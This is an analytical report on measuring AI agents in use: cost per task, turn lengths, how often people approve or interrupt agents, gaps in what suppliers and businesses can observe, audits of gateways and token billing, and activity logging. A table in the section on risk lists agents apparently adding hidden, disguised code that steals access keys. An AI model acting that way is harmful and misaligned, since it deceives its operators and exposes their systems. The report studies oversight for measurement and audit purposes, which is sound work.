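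Redwood Research's essay gives two reasons why an agent's total bill can rise. The agent may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more with human labour, or it may be using more computing for the same job. If an agent moves from one-hour tasks at $4 to eight-hour tasks at $32, its bill is eight times higher but its hourly cost is still $4. Only a rise in the hourly cost would make agents less competitive with people.

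Neither side of the comparison includes the cost of checking. For a two-hour task that costs $240 in wages, a model that costs 3% as much costs about $7 per attempt. If each attempt also takes $30 of checking and half of attempts succeed, the cost per completed task is about $74, or 31% of the wages. If the model were free, the cost would still be $60.

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that reliability limits the length of tasks on which agents are cheaper than people, and that lower prices can't raise this limit much. In the model, an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human work grows in proportion to it. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a constant risk of failure, and costs $4 for each hour the task would take a human. Ignoring the cost of checking its work, the agent is cheaper than a $120-an-hour engineer on tasks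 of up to about 10 hours. Cutting its price tenfold would extend this to about 16 hours, while doubling its horizon would extend it to about 20.

Lower prices help in this example, but a tenfold price cut helps less than doubling reliability would. The limit would also be less sharp if the risk of failure fell during a task, which Ord now thinks is likely.

The price of any given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) very roughly estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 but only five million with one from that December. Each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in those eight months. That is a factor of about five per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's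 range.

On this view, the newest abilities may be expensive when they first appear, as Ord argues, but they won't stay expensive. A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 to $2,000 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that the decline could slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which are often less reliable on unfamiliar work. A company could wait a year before automating an expensive task, unless the task is worth doing now at the higher price.

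### What data would settle the dispute

A better test would run old and new models on the same tasks, with several budgets that the agents know in advance. It would record actual bills, including failed runs, cached tokens and the cost of checking. It would also need measured costs for people doing the same tasks, but such data are scarce for long tasks.

METR (2026) has tried to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same amount of progress. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

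The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The human estimate is very uncertain, and a single contest can't establish a trend across models or kinds of work.

In most of these runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing for the agents' experiments rather than on tokens, so a comparison based only on token prices would have left out most of the cost. METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful and that a better one would cut the bill considerably.

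## What records of agents in use show

Tests measure what an agent can do when nobody helps it. Researchers need records of real work to find out how much people let agents do. Anthropic published a large study of such records in February 2026, and several groups have since measured some of the same things in other data.

### Two sources from one supplier

Anthropic used two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic runs the whole product, so it can follow entire sessions and see how long the agent works, when it asks a question and when the user stops it. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through the company's public interface. This sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic had to judge each call on its own because it can't link customers' requests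 into sessions.

A Claude model read each call along with the instructions and conversation that came before it, then estimated whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad would follow from a mistake, and 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it seems to be operating independently.

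Anthropic didn't define the levels in between and treats the scores as a way to compare actions. An action that scores 8 for autonomy is probably more independent than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as independent.

### How long an agent works before it stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

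Two later studies measured turns in Claude Code with data from outside Anthropic. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research blog jellyfishresearch, used automatically collected usage data from companies.

| Records of Claude Code | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
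|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all interactive use | September 2025 to January 2026 | 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues: open-source developers | January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch: companies | Up to late April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

The medians are closer than they look because jellyfishresearch adds one minute to the length of every turn, so its method cannot produce a figure below one minute.

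The longest turns vary more, and some contain little work. In a small sample of the longest runs, jellyfishresearch found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked on something every 10 minutes and produced no output. Turn length alone doesn't show whether an agent was waiting or solving a problem.

The length of the longest turns also depends on who is using the product. Anthropic found that the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Suppose 0.18% of experienced users' turns last more than 45 minutes, compared with 0.02% of new users' turns. If each group accounts for half of all turns, 0.10% of turns are that long and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If more new users then double the total number of turns, the share drops to 0.06% and the 99.9th percentile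 falls, even though nobody has changed their habits.

The rise in late 2025 is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. At the same rate of growth, the 99.9th percentile would have reached about three hours by September 2026. Baumann and colleagues found that it fluctuated over the eight months they studied, with no sign of a steady rise, and was 55 minutes overall, though their developers aren't typical of all users.

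### Less approval, more interruption

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other factors could contribute to the pattern. One is that longer turns give users more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, their interruption rate per turn would nearly double even if they interrupted no more often per minute.

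The other is selection. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have granted more autonomy from the beginning.

Some of the newcomers' apparent caution may also be due to the default settings. Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, and newcomers may not have changed it yet. That default no longer applies to most subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August new sessions on its main individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

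Repeating the February measurement now would show far more sessions without manual approval, but much of the increase would come from the new default. Manual approval was already nearly automatic before the change. Users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Who stops the work

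Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%) and to request missing passwords or access (12%).

People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake.

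Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in *SWE-chat*, where Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%. They call the low rate of questions surprising. The two studies may have counted clarifications differently. The example in *SWE-chat* is a call to a special tool for asking questions, while Anthropic had a model work out why the agent stopped, so a question in an ordinary message could also count. The users also differed, and about 16% of the *SWE-chat* sessions come from the project that makes the logging software.

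Neither study can establish whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary.

Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts, roughly 10 times as often as they interrupted. They told the agent that its work was broken, asked it to undo something or changed its direction. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model identified these cases, and it agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test examples. The category includes users who had changed their minds. Still, a measure based on turn length would miss corrections that users may make after an uninterrupted turn, such as asking the agent to do the work again.

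### Risk and human involvement

In the public-interface data, Anthropic grouped similar tool calls and averaged their scores. Most groups had low risk, while autonomy varied widely. These are some of the groups at the extremes:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys, disguised as normal development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
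| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. To protect privacy, it also excluded groups that came from too few customers, so an unusually dangerous agent that only one company runs wouldn't appear in these results.

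About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex work. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The 73% is the share of actions that the model classified as involving a person, not the share that people approved. In the refund example, the clerk approved one call out of 14, but the model could reasonably have classified all 14 as involving a person. Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound because it found that the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic can't see later checks by a customer's staff, which could make the estimates too low.

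Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of sessions with at least one such action could be much higher. If each session had 100 actions and irreversible ones occurred at random, that share would be 55% (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The real share is likely to be lower because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but this sample isn't enough to estimate it.

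Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A programming job with 200 calls counts 100 times as much as a customer-service case with two. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample and 90% of downloads in Stein's data on published tools, although a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool.

### How much people delegate at once

Another way to measure autonomy is to count what the agent does for each request. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of Claude and Codex records, gives an average of about eight steps and 11 tool calls per request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found around 10 actions per request in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

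The second study also found that people made, on average, about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per request in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions. It took about 12 per request for users who seemed expert in the subject and about five for novices. A long chain of actions may therefore reflect a clear and knowledgeable request as much as the user's willingness to leave the agent alone.

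People are also requesting larger pieces of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied use of OpenAI's Codex. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request for more than eight hours of work. By May 2026, that share had risen to 25.6%.

This measure would increase if people made more requests, even if the typical request stayed the same size. Suppose 1% of requests are for more than eight hours of work. A user who makes 10 requests a month has a 10% chance of making at least one that long, while a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance. The estimates also cover the work people requested, which the agent may not have completed. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the estimates as directional rather than exact.

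Some people run several agents at the same time. Johnston and colleagues looked for turns in separate conversations that overlapped by at least 30 seconds during one week in June 2026. About 89% of OpenAI staff who used Codex had overlapping turns, compared with 33% of users at other organisations and 36% of individual users. Almost 29% of those staff had five or more agents working at once.

These figures depend heavily on definitions. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that more than 60% of users run several Codex tasks at once at some point during the day. A share measured over one day should be lower than one measured over a week, so the two figures must differ in some other way, perhaps in what counts as a running task.

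Running several agents also makes total running time hard to interpret. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, and the top 1% had it working for at least 71 hours in an average day. Those 71 hours could be three agents working almost around the clock or 4,260 one-minute turns, and the three agents would be working with much more autonomy.

### Agents that businesses keep on a short lead

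In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents for coding and other work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents for banks, hospitals, technology companies and other organisations. They then concentrated on 86 survey responses about systems in service or on trial.

Of the 60 people who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers recruited people through events and their professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Even a random sample of 60 would give the first figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

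The interviews are more informative because they show why agents were limited. Teams restricted their agents on purpose, mainly to make them reliable. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the main sequence of work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works independently within each stage but can't change the order. Another agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't alter the systems. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

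Some of these systems would be workflows rather than agents under the stricter definition in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. That may explain part of the difference from coding tools, which usually choose their own steps. Software is also easier to check. Pan and colleagues note that programmers can compile and test an agent's code, while an insurer may learn of a mistake only through a later financial loss. The survey is a year old, so some companies have probably loosened their limits since.

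### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic argues that its findings point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If this is right, many businesses could supervise their agents less without getting worse results.

The longest turns grew smoothly in late 2025, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and trying more ambitious work. But users may switch to a new model gradually, which would smooth out its effect. jellyfishresearch did see a change after a release. The 99.9th percentile of turn length for Claude Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90, while Opus 4.6 stayed between 70 and 100. Even if growing trust explains the whole rise in Anthropic's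 data, this would show only that users had begun to use some of the agent's unused ability, not that any was left.

The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Improvements in the agent alone would produce both changes. To demonstrate an overhang, Anthropic would need to show that the December sessions would have gone just as well with fewer interventions.

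Anthropic compares its longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while the horizon was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same amount of work. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which many users wouldn't accept.

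The short median turn doesn't support the argument either. A question about what a line of code does takes only seconds to answer, and the turn wouldn't be longer if the user trusted the agent more.

Comparing OpenAI's staff with its customers gives better support. Johnston and colleagues reason that if a model's ability alone determined how people use agents, use would be similar wherever that model is available. But OpenAI's staff delegate far more than its customers do. They are unusually skilled with agents, have no usage limits and do work that suits agents, so other companies couldn't necessarily delegate as much. Still, the comparison suggests that habits and working arrangements hold back some users more than the model does, though it doesn't show that the additional work is good.

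Baumann and colleagues offer some evidence that code written almost entirely by agents may be less secure. A scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a single rule about software settings accounted for a third of the weaknesses. Still, an agent that can finish a program alone may not be able to finish it securely, so the size of any overhang depends on the standard the owner sets.

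In all these records, the typical stretch of unsupervised work is short, and a small group of users lets agents work alone for far longer. The records don't show whether the typical user is too cautious, because they contain little about results. Anthropic can't see what happens to code after a session, and the data from Baumann and colleagues are missing sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent wrote. The main studies of Claude Code and Codex also leave out agents that run from scripts with no user present, which may be the most autonomous of all.

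An experiment would be more convincing if a company assigned similar jobs at random to frequent or occasional human check-ins, then had reviewers judge the results without knowing how often humans had checked in. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this can't replace an experiment because those customers chose to switch and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

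## Why outside and in-house models are hard to measure

When a business runs an agent on a third-party model, the business and the supplier each hold part of the evidence about how the agent works. A business that trains its own model can keep all the records, but it has to do its own testing and work out its own costs.

### Who can see what

| Evidence | Supplier of the model | Business running the agent | Outside evaluator |
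|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to and from the model | Yes, while it keeps logs | Yes, apart from hidden reasoning | Only if someone shares it |
| Which requests belong to one session | Often not | Yes | Only if someone shares it |
| The scaffold and its approval rules | Only what appears in the requests | Yes, unless another company built it | Only if the code is public |
| Human review after the agent finishes | No | Yes, if it keeps records | No |
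| The model's full reasoning | Yes | Often only a summary | Often only a summary |
| Training and later changes to the model | Yes | Only what the supplier announces | Only what the supplier announces |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls part of this problem the "observability gap". The supplier sees calls to its model, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The owner of a website sees what the agent does on the site, but not the model calls or the account behind those actions.

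Suppose the shop's refund agent uses a third-party model. The supplier can read the customer's complaint and the model's request to issue the refund. The scaffold then holds that request for 80 seconds while the clerk checks it. If the next message to the model contains only the result of the refund, the supplier can't tell that the clerk checked the request, and the agent seems to have acted alone.

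It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and count the complaint as human involvement, even though the person who wrote it isn't directing the agent. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which an agent is moderating a user's message. Because of such mistakes, Anthropic treats its 73% figure for human involvement as an upper bound.

Linking requests into sessions would help. Because each request usually repeats the history so far, a supplier could try to match requests that begin with the same text. This would fail when a scaffold replaces old history with a summary, or when several agents with separate histories share the work. Anthropic wants AI companies to work together on a reliable method that protects privacy.

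Some agents involve a third company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, lets businesses build agents from templates and runs them on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

Outside researchers usually see even less. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could lead Claude to put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read them to check. The groups first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there produced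 misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude's users. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

### Changes on the supplier's side

A business with complete logs can still misread them if the supplier's service changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. This misrouting affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

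Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules, which protect customers, also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users had complained about, so even the supplier couldn't freely examine the evidence.

The scaffold can change too. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made the product worse in March and April 2026:

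- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance.

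A company that counted human corrections during those weeks might have blamed its staff or concluded that its tasks had become harder. Businesses that used Claude through the public interface with their own scaffolds avoided these problems, but this setup wouldn't have protected them from the misrouting in 2025.

### Is it the model the business paid for?

Many businesses buy models through a gateway, a service that offers several suppliers' models through one interface. The company running the gateway could also change the model without telling anyone. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography.

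Researchers first sent a set of questions to 24 models through the suppliers' official interfaces and trained a classifier for each model, using features such as whether the answer was correct and the number and length of the reasoning steps. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of responses from the official GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of responses, with three gateways below 50%.

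A low share suggests that the gateway used another model, but it isn't proof. An honest gateway might add its own instructions or change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that tries to allow for such differences:

1. The tester runs a genuine copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each response from the gateway would be. The score is (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
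2. The tester adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero. This removes most differences that affect all the responses together.
3. The tester counts responses that still score above 3 and compares the number with results from the genuine model under many legitimate settings.

If the scores followed a normal curve, a genuine response would exceed 3 only about once in 740 tries. If a gateway secretly used another model for 10% of 200 requests, about 20 responses would come from the substitute, and some of these should stand out.

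The test raised false alarms at most 7% of the time on each of 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. The requests cost less than $0.16. However, under ordinary user settings, one version of the previous Qwen model went undetected at 10% substitution and was detected only 7% of the time at 25% substitution. Swapping in a similar older model may therefore be tempting and hard to detect.

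*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also compares responses with those from a genuine copy of the model. Its test is meant to detect compressed and fine-tuned versions of the model as well as different models. An adapted version of the test detected none of the 10% substitutions in the *API-TAIL* comparison, but the developers of a rival test designed that comparison.

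Both methods require a copy of the claimed model, so customers can't use them for models that suppliers keep private. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For these models, a customer can compare a gateway with the official interface, but wouldn't detect a change the supplier had made to both.

Published tests of agents may also describe a different model from the one they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial interfaces used in 187 academic papers. It audited three of the interfaces and found evidence of false claims about the model in some cases.

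### Why tokens and bills are hard to compare

Each model has a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, so the token count for the same page can differ from one model to another. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but the new tokenizer produces up to about 35% more tokens from the same text. The software developer Simon Willison measured a larger increase of 46% for one long text, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335.

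The change in cost also depends on how much the model writes. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* found that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts, for customers of the gateway OpenRouter who had moved from Opus 4.6. But Anthropic reported better token use on its own coding test. A company that switches models should compare the cost of similar tasks before and after.

Customers are charged for hidden reasoning tokens as output but can't count them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, which would cost about 6.6 cents at $25 per million.

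The visible text doesn't determine the token count either, because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model generates "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, and a dishonest provider bills the customer for seven. The paper proposes a sequential test, which adds evidence response by response until there is enough to reach a decision.

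*Token Inflation* (2026) argues that giving customers more information won't guarantee an accurate token count if the provider controls that information. It shows how a provider could manipulate PALACE, an existing method of estimating the amount of hidden reasoning. Tying the count to trusted execution, in which protected hardware certifies what a program did, would give a stronger guarantee but would require the provider's cooperation.

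Even an accurate count can include padding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested for this by sending each question twice, the second time with an added prompt that encourages a longer answer. The added prompt makes a normal service's answer much longer, but it has less effect on a service that already encourages long answers. In tests on four models, the method detected about 85% of padding, with false alarms below 2%.

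Chen and colleagues then flagged seven of 15 real services. At a 2% false-alarm rate, 15 honest services would produce 0.3 flags on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But real services may differ from the four test models. The researchers also count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so the result is better evidence of hidden changes than of fraud.

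In the study by Lin and colleagues, most bills for GPT-4o matched the gateway's published prices and reported token counts, but two of the ten gateways charged 7.6% and 62.8% more than these implied. A third gateway followed its own price list but charged $10.14 for roughly the same work that cost $2.27 from the official supplier. A high cost per task may therefore reflect the reseller's prices more than the agent's work.

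### Models that a business trains itself

Many self-trained models start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A business that runs such a model on its own computers can record all requests, reasoning text and tool calls, and it decides when the model changes.

The original developer's test results no longer describe a model after fine-tuning. Training an agent on past refunds might make it faster at routine cases but worse at recognising an unusual one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the whole deployment, including the model version, scaffold, tools, access rights and hosting. A supplier's results could still be useful evidence, but couldn't replace the bank's own tests.

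This could mean a lot of testing. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing the platform's limits once and applying the result to every agent built on it. If the platform blocks all agents from making payments, for example, the block would not need to be tested again for each one. Each agent would still need tests of whether it does its job well.

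Running a model in-house also creates new ways for it to fail. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests the computer processes together). A business that tests its model on a server with little traffic could miss a similar fault that appears when hundreds of customers use it at once.

Test cases can also leak into training. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model on two years of refund records, then tests it on 100 cases from the same records. The model may have learned the answers to those cases instead of how to judge a refund. The shop should set aside the test cases before training, preferably ones that arrived after all the training examples, and remove near-duplicates.

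Using the test to choose between versions of a model can inflate the chosen version's score, even if no version trains on the test. Suppose the shop makes 20 versions of its model, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests them all on 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 87% on average, through luck alone. The shop needs a second set of unused cases to estimate the true success rate of the version it picks.

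### One refund at three costs

Processing the refund in the first example cost $0.60 in model usage. At Opus 4.7's prices, this could be 100,000 input tokens ($0.50) and 4,000 output tokens ($0.10), ignoring any discount for cached text.

Now suppose the shop considers running its own model. A server costs $480 a day, whether or not anyone uses it, and can handle up to 4,800 refunds. Fine-tuning costs $36,500, and the model lasts a year, which adds $100 a day. Staff who test and maintain it cost another $220 a day. The formula is:

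Cost per refund = (server + training + staff cost per day) ÷ refunds per day

| Cost per refund | Supplier's model | Own model, 200 refunds a day | Own model, 4,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use or server | $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.12 |
| Training | Included in the price | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| Testing and maintenance staff | Not counted | $1.10 | $0.06 |
| Total | $0.60 | $4.00 | $0.20 |

(The last column's parts add up to slightly more than $0.20 because of rounding.)

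The cost per refund differs by a factor of 20 between the two in-house cases, even though the agent does the same work in both. The shop would need about 1,333 refunds a day to match the supplier's price. If it had to retrain the model every three months at the same cost each time, the cost of training would rise to $400 a day and the break-even point to about 1,833 refunds a day.

The comparison slightly favours the supplier, because the shop should also test a model it buys. It also assumes that both models succeed equally often and need the same amount of checking.

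These figures also measure different things. The supplier's $0.60 is a price, which may be above or below what the supplier spends. The $4.00 is an average cost, but one more refund on a mostly idle server would cost almost nothing. A report that compares agents by cost should therefore state how busy the hardware was and how long the business expects to use the model.

### What developers disclose

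A buyer could avoid some of this work if developers published more about their agents. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public about their 30 agents at the end of 2025:

| Information | Number of agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
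| No information about testing by a third party | 23 |

Information was also scarce for the most autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, of which only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

A developer may have done testing even if the index lists none. The researchers used public sources and gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index is also nearly a year old, so some developers have probably published more since.

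### Identifiers, logs and retesting

The scaffold could link requests by attaching the same random number to every request in a session. It could also mark which actions a person had approved. This would take little effort, but the supplier could then reconstruct a customer's whole working process instead of seeing separate steps. The supplier would also have to trust the customer's approval marks.

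Identifying the agent is a separate problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a lasting identifier for each running copy of an agent, so investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart. At the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 agents in the index published stable identifying details that websites could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

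Of the agents examined, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. But a signature doesn't show whether a person approved the action, and an identifier that never changes could let websites track the agent's user across visits.

*Who Owns This Agent?* describes a way to trace an agent without a permanent identifier. An authority puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, then asks the model's supplier to search its logs for that text within a short period. This limits the search, but the supplier has to keep logs, and the agent's owner might alter the text before it reaches the model. If the owner runs the model in-house, the authority has no supplier to ask.

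Fuller activity logs would help both auditors and the people an agent affects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording the original request, the agent's permissions, each tool call, the data it used, and any checks or escalations. A customer would see only the action that concerned them, while an auditor would also see the model and scaffold versions. Limiting access this way reduces the privacy risk, but the business would still hold a detailed record of its customers and staff. A manager could use it to monitor how quickly each clerk approves refunds.

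Combining logs from several companies is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction, while an agent's work may span several organisations whose clocks don't match. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that it doesn't define a format for an agent's session log. Two companies could therefore keep logs that are hard to combine.

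Retesting after each change would deal with outdated results. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that invalidate earlier results from those that need only a partial retest or none. But a business can only retest after changes it knows about, so with a third-party model it may also need to run a small test regularly to detect unannounced changes.

The cost depends on how small a change the business wants to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 290 independent test tasks before the change and 290 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would require about 2,900 each time. At $0.60 per task, each round would cost about $175 for the larger fall or $1,750 for the smaller one, excluding the cost of checking the results. Using the same tasks in both rounds could reduce the number needed.

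Large evaluations also take time. METR says its time-horizon evaluations involve about 1,000 runs and usually take at least one to two weeks. The instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was in place for only four days, so such an evaluation would have finished after Anthropic removed it.

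## Whether people rely on agents when they should

Even a business that knows exactly how often its agent is right will get poor results if its staff approve the agent's mistakes or redo its correct work. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in aircraft, ships and factories long before AI agents existed.

### Trust and reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help them, often because of false alarms. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of normal flights, about 10 of every 11 alarms will be false, and pilots will soon learn to ignore them. An agent that asks for approval of hundreds of harmless actions creates a similar problem.

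*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A clerk who distrusts the refund agent might still approve its work because 40 customers are waiting, and one who trusts it might do a refund by hand because that is quicker. A survey about trust therefore can't replace a record of when people relied on the agent.

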